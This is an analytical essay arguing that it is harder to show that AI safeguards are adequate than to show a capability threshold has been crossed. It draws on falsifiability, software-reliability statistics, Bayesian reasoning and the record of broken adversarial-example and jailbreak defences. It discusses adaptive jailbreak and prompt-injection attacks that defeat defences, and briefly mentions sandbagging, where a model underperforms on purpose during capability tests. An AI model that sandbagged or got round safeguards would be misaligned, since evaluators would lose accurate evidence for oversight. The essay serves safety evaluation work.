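# Why it is harder to show that AI safeguards are adequate than that a capability threshold has been crossed

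## Two claims that need different evidence

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for the worst things those models might help someone do, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. Most of these policies rest on an if-then promise. Holden Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, gave its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of them had set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation group METR. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not get adequate mitigations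 ready in time. It has since loosened that commitment.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Researchers call this extra help uplift.

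Safeguards are any measures meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous ability or stealing the model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests and answers they judge harmful. They also limit who gets access and guard the files that hold the trained model. A classifier will block some harmless requests too, and each of those is a false positive. A developer could prevent misuse by blocking every request, but then it would have no usable product.

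To keep an if-then promise, a developer has to establish two things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). "Enabling capability thresholds" mark the abilities that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. "Acceptable training or deployment thresholds" are the criteria for going ahead once safeguards are in place. Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold means supporting a capability claim, "this model can do X", while going ahead afterwards depends on an adequacy claim, "these safeguards keep the risk from X below a stated level".

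### What one success proves

The capability claim is existential. It asserts that at least one way of running the model (some prompt, set of tools and number of tries) gets X done. One success proves it, however many failures came before. The adequacy claim in its plainest form is universal. It asserts that every attack fails, whoever the attacker is, whatever the method, and whenever it happens while the model is in use. One serious success refutes it, but a list of failed attacks cannot prove it, because the list leaves out people who have not tried yet.

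Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he argued that a single counterexample can falsify a universal law, but no number of observations can verify one, since the next case may contradict it. The reverse holds for claims that something exists, which one instance can verify but no limited search can falsify. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about programs in 1970, when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

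Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that observing a computer system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. One counterexample can refute a claim that certain measures suffice, typically when an attacker "steps outside" the defender's assumptions about how attacks work. Mathematical proof does not remove the problem, because every security proof relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do. Herley applied the same argument to pessimistic claims. Nothing could refute "Somebody will break this one day", because it gives no date. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that the password is safe nor confirms the warnings against it. A claim that safeguards are adequate must therefore specify a time period to be testable.

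OpenAI's model Astra, released in September 2026, is a current example with both kinds of evidence. One way for a model to meet the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In tests that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes, Astra built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. It built another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator control. These tests are enough to show that Astra can do these things, even without a theory of how it works.

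OpenAI also had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and its grounds for that judgment look quite different. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Red teams, whom a developer asks to attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do, were still at work. OpenAI also had monitoring and a round-the-clock response team as a backup. All of this concerns either attacks that someone has already thought of or arrangements for dealing with the rest.

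One success is not always enough to establish a capability claim. A threshold that refers to "many" well-protected systems covers more than one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to generalise from its examples. A threshold defined as uplift to novices requires comparing novices who have the model with those who do not. A single success shows that the feat is possible, but not how reliably the model can repeat it or how much difference that makes to anyone.

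### Presence and absence

"The model cannot do X" is also a universal claim, so the distinction is not between capabilities and safeguards. The claim means that no prompt, tool, further training or amount of persistence will get the model to do X. When a model fails a test, the testers have to ask whether they tried hard enough to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or other safeguards, because a refusal from the ordinary version can be mistaken for an inability.

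On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had the working exploits and concluded that the model met the threshold. Anthropic has been unable to settle a similar question about biological risk for longer. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

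So the deeper divide is between showing that something exists and showing that it doesn't, which is harder. Showing that safeguards are adequate always means showing that there is no feasible way to get past them. Developers face the same difficulty with a capability only when they want to claim that the model lacks it.

A developer who cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can treat it as though it has and apply the safeguards anyway, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. This costs money but requires no proof that the model has the capability. I don't see a similar option for a developer who is unsure whether the safeguards are adequate.

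 It can add more of them, and then the same question comes up about the larger set, or it can hold the model back.

### A limit on risk

Few engineers would claim that safeguards are adequate in the sense of having no vulnerabilities. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. No system of significant size is free of vulnerabilities, so a standard of perfection classes all such systems as insecure and does not distinguish good defences from bad ones.

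A developer can sensibly claim that the risk stays under some limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case with such a limit, in which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

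Under a limit like that, one breach need not refute the claim. Someone may get a single forbidden answer out of a model and still be far from having a weapon. A universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a field, is much more serious because it gives the attacker reliable help throughout the project. It also matters how much skill and time the breach took, how many people could repeat it, and how quickly the developer notices. An actual event with 1,000 deaths would nearly refute the claim, because such an event would almost never occur in the first year if the one-in-ten-million figure were correct.

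Allowing risk up to a limit, rather than requiring zero risk, makes the adequacy claim reasonable but harder to test, because someone has to supply a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and that the existing figures often come from expert opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can often use records of component failures. It would also take impossibly long to confirm a very small failure rate by running the system and observing it.

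### An opponent who chooses the test

Risk management in aviation deals mostly with unintended failures, as the Forum points out, while AI developers have to worry much more about deliberate misuse. Unlike a faulty aircraft part, a person misusing a model is an adaptive adversary, who studies the defence and changes method in response.

A refusal rate measured on a sample of prompts does not show how easily an attacker can succeed. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% measures only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring around it. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of getting through at least once in eight tries. If instead 8.5% of the prompts always worked and the others never did, an attacker who found a working prompt could keep using it indefinitely. The average is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which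 one holds. Real attackers will also write prompts that were never in the sample.

Evidence that a safeguard is adequate becomes weaker over time. A red-team result shows how a defence held up against particular people with the tools and knowledge they had that week. After release, there are more attackers, who can read about the methods that failed, share the ones that worked, and use newer AI models to search for others. The developer can patch holes, which helps, but the defence in use is then no longer the one the red team tested. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry, but it declines to guarantee this where there are "continually adaptive attackers".

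Capability tests mostly avoid this problem. The exception is when a model underperforms on purpose, which OpenAI tracks as sandbagging. This makes only negative results less reliable, because a working exploit proves the model has the ability, whatever it was trying to do.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Negative evidence, meaning that someone looked for a thing and did not find it, is still useful. How much it shows depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it had been there. Someone who looks for keys on a bare table and sees none has learned that they are not there, but someone who only glances into a dark attic has learned very little.

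Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a serious hole exists in a set of safeguards, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find the hole if there is one. Assume that the searchers never report a hole that does not exist. If they find nothing, the probability that a hole exists all the same is

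*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose 50 of 100 sets of safeguards have a serious hole, so that *p* is 50%. A strong search, with a 90% chance of finding a hole, exposes 45 of the 50. That leaves 55 sets in which the searchers found nothing, and 5 of those, or about 9%, have a hole. A weak search, with a 20% chance, exposes only 10. That leaves 90 sets with nothing found, and 40 of those, or about 44%, have a hole. Both teams could truthfully report "we found no serious hole", but this is substantial reassurance only after the strong search, because the weak one barely lowers the chance of a hole from the original 50%.

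If either team finds a hole, the probability that one exists becomes 100%, whatever the value of *d*. This is Dijkstra's asymmetry expressed in terms of probability. A reader needs to know how good the search was only when interpreting a failure to find anything.

The starting probability matters too. If experience suggested that 90% of such systems have a serious hole, a strong search that found nothing would still leave the probability at about 47%, higher than the 44% left by the weak search in the first example. Repeating a search helps only to the extent that the repeats are independent. Five independent weak searches that all find nothing would lower the probability to about 25%, compared with 44% after one. But if the search is weak because its method can reach only one hole in five, running the same method five times leaves the probability at 44%.

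The hardest quantity to estimate is *d*. Someone who thinks a search was equally likely to be the strong one or the weak one should end up at about 31% after it finds nothing. Developers can try to measure *d* by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the searchers find. But planted weaknesses are of kinds somebody has already thought of, so the estimate will be too high if the real hole is of a kind nobody has thought of.

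## Life-critical software and the limits of testing

Engineers met this problem decades earlier, when computers began to take over the flight controls of airliners. The target most often quoted for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. The US rule formally left software faults out of the figure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), thought it unreasonable to exempt software when regulators treat other risks numerically. They concluded that nobody could show that complex software met such a target, as did two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability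 of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year.

Software fails because of design faults that are present from the start, not because it wears out. A fault causes a failure when the program receives an input that triggers it. These failures look random only because the program's surroundings (weather, sensors, pilots) supply inputs in an unpredictable order. Butler and Finelli could therefore treat a program as having a small, fixed probability of failing on each input, and the statistics below depend on this assumption.

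### The rule of three

Suppose a program gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, and that it has the same probability *p* of failing on each. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty runs of *n* tests would finish without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the upper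 bound on its rate is one in 1,000.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To show that it fails no more than once per billion hours on average, they need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Engineers can run copies side by side, but a thousand copies would still need 340 years each. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000.

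Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that seldom have to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need 16 days of testing. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three does not give the probability that the program will survive its next thousand hours. For that, Littlewood and Strigini applied Bayes' rule to the failure rate itself. Imagine an observer who knows so little that every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and who then watches the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. High rates now look implausible, because a program with failure rate λ would survive that long with probability e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each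 still is, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours comes to

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, which is too low given how many flights there are. Its chance of lasting a further billion hours is about one in a million.

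Littlewood and Strigini accept that no engineer starts from ignorance, and their formula allows for earlier beliefs, but those beliefs then determine nearly all of the result. Someone who tests a system for only a thousand hours can conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before testing.

A company might base such a belief on its record with the same development method. If all of its *n* earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

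Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures the system had reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times that average. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend of improvement in six experimental programs to the target failure rate and found that the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long run without failures before the fix is weaker evidence that the software is reliable afterwards.

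### What the engineers did instead

The avionics industry's own standard calls for good development practice and documentation rather than an estimate of the probability of software errors after testing. Its drafters had looked for a way to make that estimate but decided that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini called this an insufficient method of certification, adopted because a sufficient one did not exist. According to *Design for validation*, the British aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, although its head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the software.

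British nuclear regulators relied less on software. Their guidelines did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. If the plant needed a lower risk than that, separate protection systems had to provide the rest of the reduction. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of one in 10,000, which is a feasible amount of testing.

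Other engineers turned to mathematical proof, usually of a part of the system. A proof can cover every input at once, which no test can. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce these. They also cautioned that a proof applies to a formal model of the product, which may not match the actual product in the aircraft. Later experience with CompCert supports both the promise of proof and the concern about the model. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved its central stages correct. The researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in total. *The HACMS program* reports that the bugs in CompCert were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor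 time revealed no bugs in CompCert of the kind he found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

Safety cases, which AI developers have since borrowed, let a developer combine test results, proofs and development records in one argument. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, breaks such an argument into claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that links the two. This makes gaps in the argument easier to find but does not by itself supply the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long test without failures raised justified confidence only modestly.

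### Do separate programs fail separately?

Redundancy seemed to offer a way round the arithmetic, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, then two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. A system running once a second would then have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the same three versions could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1%.

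Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

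Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one had forgotten that three points on a line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Programs from both universities contained some of the same mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them.

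Some inputs are harder than others, which is enough to make failures coincide even when the teams writing the programs never influence each other. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

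The programs were small, none much over 1,000 lines, and most were written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, and other experiments found that it does improve reliability, though by much less than independence would imply. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Interest has returned now that language models write code cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. If one model writes them all, the versions may share mistakes, which is a reason to check for these before multiplying failure probabilities.

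The same caution applies to layers of AI safeguards. If a model's refusals, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each missed one harmful request in 100, and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same request only one time in a million. But a request disguised as a chemistry exercise is hard for all three to catch, particularly if the developer trained them on similar examples.

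Experiments also cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli wrote of such experiments, "Negative results are possible, but never positive results." In their example, two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers might take that as support for independence.

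### Defences that nobody can argue out

Security engineers have tried to borrow these methods. The *Conference Report* of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance describes how two researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden tried to measure a system's security by the effort needed to break in, rather than hours of operation. They had students attack a system and found that the times between breaches appeared to be exponentially distributed, like those between random failures, with an average of four hours. That average is usable for those students and that system, but it is a much weaker guide to how long a professional would take, or the same students once they have learned what works.

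Herley argued that observation can reveal insecurity but never security. It follows that observation can refute a claim that a set of measures is *sufficient* for security, but not a claim that a measure is *necessary*. For example, refuting the claim that a secure password must contain a special character would require a password that lacks one and is known to be secure, which observation cannot provide.

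The weaker claim that a measure improves security is nearly as hard to refute. If people who adopt the measure fare no better than people who don't, its proponents can say that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, or that attackers currently have an easier way in. Some attacks are also so rare that a fair comparison would need millions of users over several years. Because any of these explanations may be right, the measure stays in place.

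New attacks therefore give people reasons to add defences, but no observation gives them a reason to remove any. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. To follow it, someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of pi. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes the same pressure in organisations, where adding a control is easier to defend than removing one.

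Herley's way out of the ratchet is to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference, and then check whether it does. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), cite researchers who did this for the rule that users must change their passwords regularly. They found that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones, so the main reason for the rule was wrong. Showing this took decades, though, and required data that organisations rarely share.

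For AI developers, the ratchet applies to whether each safeguard is needed, not to whether the whole set is adequate. A classifier that blocks harmless requests inconveniences users every day, yet developers cannot tell from a year without incidents whether it prevented any or could be safely removed.

### Proof against a stated attacker

Cryptographers can prove that a scheme is secure under stated assumptions. They define what an attacker can see and do, how much computation it can use, and what would count as a break. They then prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed unless some mathematical problem is easier than they assume, usually by showing that any successful attack could be turned into a way of solving that problem. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided that they stay within those limits.

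Herley and van Oorschot accept the proofs but not the inference from the mathematical system to the real one. They still find a formal guarantee useful in practice because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An auditor can then focus on a short list of assumptions instead of having to worry about everything.

Attackers can also read the list of attacks that a defence has been shown to resist, and look for others. DFC, a candidate in the late-1990s competition to choose a new US encryption standard, came with a proof that it resisted certain kinds of attack. Other researchers then devised attacks outside the proof's framework that worked on reduced versions of the cipher. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, DFC's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

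The operating-system core seL4 is a more striking case because its proof was so thorough. The proof took 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, and it established that programs could not read data they had no right to. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor takes, appeared four years later. The proof contained no error on this point, but it had not included timing among the things an attacker could observe. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) uses the case to argue that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, and that researchers should treat each new attack as a counterexample, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw. This is a sensible way to improve defences, but it does not establish when a defence has become adequate.

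For language models, it is hard even to specify the attacker model. Cryptographers can define a break as recovering a key, but nobody has a comparable definition of giving meaningful help with a weapon. Machine-learning researchers can certify that small, precisely defined changes to an input will not alter a classifier's output, but attacks on language models consist of ordinary language, and rephrasing a request can change it by more than the certification covers.

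### When attackers choose the inputs

The rule of three assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted on this even for aircraft, since a program's reliability varies from one user to another. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. The cosine mistake in the interceptor programs caused between 71 and 206 failures in a million random cases, depending on the version. An enemy who knew about the mistake could have tried to produce borderline angles every time, and the failure rate in random cases would not have predicted how often the programs failed against that enemy.

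The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Neither holds for attackers, who learn from refusals and share what works. The rule also works only if someone recognises each failure. Knight and Leveson had a reference program to compare against, but a person who has got dangerous help from a model has good reason to keep quiet, so failures may have occurred even if none were recorded.

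Even a large amount of ordinary use can leave security flaws undiscovered. Böhme points out that Manfred Paul broke into all four major web browsers at a 2024 hacking competition. Chrome alone had about 3.5 billion users. One hour of browsing by each of them would exceed the three billion hours that no aircraft engineer could hope to collect. Yet all that use had not led the developers to the flaws Paul found.

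Counting attackers instead of inputs partly repairs the rule. If 30 people each spend a month attacking a system and all fail, the bound is that at most about 10% of such people would succeed with a month's work. The 30 would have to work separately and have the same tools as the people who will attack the system later. They would also have to be a fair sample of those people, and nobody can draw that sample in advance.

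## Machine-learning defences that passed their own tests

Several times since 2017, machine-learning researchers have gone back to defences that looked strong when they were published and counted how many survived new attacks. They began with defences meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "lorry", and an adversarial example is an input altered slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

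Defending an image classifier is an easier problem than protecting a language model, because everyone can agree on what counts as a break. For example, researchers often test defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds if the altered picture obeys this rule and the classifier names the wrong object. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it gets right under every change the rule allows.

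### The record

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences and defeated them all. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). It found none robust, although most had reported attack success rates near zero.

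Two of these 44 defences held, but only in the sense that the attacks did not contradict the original papers' claims. Both used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of the two classified only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The 44 are not a random sample, and someone who wants to break defences may pick the ones that look breakable. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by reporting on every defence they initially selected. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one automated test on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but one were less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Most of the reductions were smaller than that, so overstatement was much more common than total failure.

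The original authors of each defence had looked for weaknesses and found none that refuted their claim. Suppose each search had a 90% chance of exposing a serious flaw. By Bayes' rule, for 42 flawed defences and two sound ones to remain, there must have been about 210 flawed defences for every sound one before testing. I find it easier to believe that the searches were weak.

Independent checks were also scarce. In 2019 there was about one paper re-examining old defences for every ten proposing new ones, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), the field's main guide to testing. Governments have since begun testing deployed models by attacking them, notably through the UK AI Security Institute.

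### Where the reasoning went wrong

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. They ask authors to start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and authors should then attack their own defence as that attacker would.

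Many researchers tested new defences with attacks tuned against earlier ones, which might fail simply because the new defence was different. The remedy was to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test. The share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from this period, when adaptive testing was becoming common. Their developers had often reused an attack designed for a different defence.

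People testing their own defence may also stop too soon, because after months of work they hope to see attacks fail. Attacks often fail because of a mistake in running them, so Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the search itself. If the tester lifts the limit on how much the attacker may change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. An attack that still fails is faulty. Testers can also try a new attack on a defence they know to be weak, or double the effort and see whether more attempts succeed. These checks help to estimate *d*, the chance that a search finds an existing hole, but a search that passes them may still not be thorough.

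*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows one honest way to handle the remaining uncertainty. It evaluates several language-model defences against an attacker who knows each of them, and it reports one defence as not adaptively tested because the budget did not cover an adaptive attack on it.

A checklist does not solve the problem either. The 2019 guide includes a long one, with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient", and Croce and Hein found that papers trying to follow the guide could still get their evaluations wrong. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence was merely confusing the usual attacks, and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers nonetheless began to assume that a defence with none of the signs did not have this fault. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation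 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences have the fault without showing the signs.

Researchers often test language models by reusing a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. Against two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure was accurate for the standard set, but it should not be read as a forecast of how often attackers will succeed after release.

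An average success rate can also understate how vulnerable a classifier is. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 pictures, and each fools the classifier on a different ten. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try all three will succeed on 30 of the pictures. The guide recommends recording, for each picture, whether *any* attack worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction for language models. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think worst-case robustness has barely improved.

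A tester can measure the wrong thing even when the attack is held constant. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, but found a statistically significant benefit from the defence in either three of four test conditions or none. The result depended on what text the evaluation let the defence read, and a stronger attack would not have exposed this error.

### What a common test can settle

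One response was to have someone other than a defence's developers test it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of classifiers, all tested with the same four attacks. Each attack is run only on the pictures that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks, so a picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four.

The ranking excludes some kinds of classifier, including those that behave randomly, because their designs tend to defeat automated attacks without making the classifier much more secure. The test is fairly reliable for the remaining kinds, but its organisers still invite outsiders to design attacks for individual entries. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools a classifier on 30 pictures out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack could lower that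 bound.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 models then in the ranking. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 under the 8-step rule classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. Under attack, the robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28%. So after about a decade of work on a small and clearly defined problem, the top-ranked defence still misclassified about a quarter of attacked pictures.

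### A guarantee around one picture

Other researchers tried to prove that classifiers were robust. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if someone can prove that no change to the image below a stated size will alter its answer. Like a cryptographic proof, such a proof covers unknown attacks within that limit as well as known ones.

The best-known method for large classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. The defender makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. An ordinary classifier then labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

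Suppose that the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability *p*, which is more than one half. An attacker now makes a small change to the original picture. The noisy copies of the altered picture scatter around a slightly different centre, but the two clouds of copies overlap heavily, because the noise is much larger than the change. The share of copies labelled "cat" therefore cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out how far it could fall for the least favourable classifier consistent with *p*, and found that "cat" keeps its majority as long as the change is smaller than

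*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ at 0.5, *R* is about 0.64 when *p* is 90% and about 1.16 when *p* is 99%. A version of the formula that also uses the probability of the runner-up label can give a larger certified radius.

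The defender cannot compute *p* exactly, so they estimate it from the copies. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99.7%, which makes *R* about 1.37. The rule's assumptions did not hold for attackers' attempts, but they hold here because the defender generates the noise and can make every draw independent.

A radius of 1 is enough to change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time:

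| Radius of the guarantee | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. Certificates tend to understate robustness while attacks tend to overstate it, so the true figure lies between the two.

The guarantee is that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a picture an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong label. They imagine a useless classifier that gives the same answer with 75% probability for every picture, and would still earn a certificate for each one. Rotating a picture can also take it outside the certified radius without changing its content. They worry that people who hear "guaranteed" will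 drop their other protections.

### Why meaning has no radius

Testing a classifier in a small neighbourhood around a picture makes sense because the right answer should stay the same throughout it. Changing a few pixels slightly does not turn a cat into a dog. Researchers treated this test as a minimum and never thought it covered every realistic attack, but a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

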